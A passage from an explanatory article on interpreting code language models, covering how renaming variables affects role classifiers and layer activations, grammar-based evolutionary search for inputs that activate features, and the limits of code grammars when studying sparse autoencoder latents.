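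The effect of an unnatural name depends on the feature. Vasson and colleagues gave variables neutral names and reran their role classifiers without retraining them. The scores fell by only 0.6 to 1.7 points out of 100, from about 0.89 to 0.88. Most of the information about a variable's role therefore comes from something other than its name, although the comments and other names in the program remained as clues. But the classifiers changed 10.8 per cent of their decisions about variables with a role and 12.4 per cent of those about variables without it. Renaming could therefore affect a conclusion drawn from a single synthesized program, even though its average effect is small.

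Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, replaced all user-defined variable names with random strings of two to seven letters and digits. They ran each program's original tests to check that it still worked. They limited the length to avoid off-distribution names, but a name such as "k3vq" is still unnatural in every respect except length.

For each layer, they averaged the activations over all tokens and compared the averages for the original and renamed programs. The averages were most alike in the middle layers, about 8 to 15 in Llama 3.1 8B and 31 to 43 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Averages over many tokens tend to be similar even for different programs, so the variation in similarity between layers is more informative than the level of similarity. This variation suggests that strange names are less of a problem for studying features in the middle of the network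 than for studying those near the input or output.

### Grammars and newer models

CuBERT, Code2Vec and Code2Seq are small by current standards, and the results from 2022 may not carry over to newer models. In October 2026, Vasson and colleagues listed several dozen studies of how language models process code. The list includes experiments with edited programs, classifiers trained on activations, and changes to the activations themselves, but no search that evolves programs under a grammar to activate a feature. The method therefore doesn't seem to have become a standard tool for current models.

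*Searching for Quality* (Applis, Marang and Panichella, 2023) takes a related approach but keeps its programs closer to natural code. It started with real Java methods and evolved sequences of changes that should not affect the right answer. The search favoured sequences that altered Code2Vec's output a lot with few changes. It lowered the model's F1, a standard measure of accuracy, by 10 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for random search in the same time. The search targeted wrong predictions, but the same procedure could target a feature's activation.

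Grammatical evolution could also start from real methods, since any program that the grammar covers can be written as a genome. It could then choose each rule as often as programmers use it. In the toy grammar, if the three kinds of statement are equally likely, the probability that a program opens with three loops, each directly inside the last, is 1 in 27. If loops make up 5 per cent of choices in real code, the probability falls to 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But these frequencies ignore context, so they wouldn't prevent a loop whose condition never changes. A language model that predicts each choice from the program so far could make such loops less likely.

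A grammar for code is a more serious limitation when the network under study is a general language model, because it excludes most of the model's natural inputs. Vasson and colleagues describe a sparse autoencoder latent in Gemma 3 4B that is active on code that keeps the smallest value found so far. The latent is also active on ordinary prose about finding the lowest fares, and its public description is "highest or lowest extremes". A search restricted to programs evolved under the grammar of Java or Python would not lead a researcher to that prose, and might suggest that the latent detects only the programming pattern. A corpus that mixes code with other text could contain both kinds of input.
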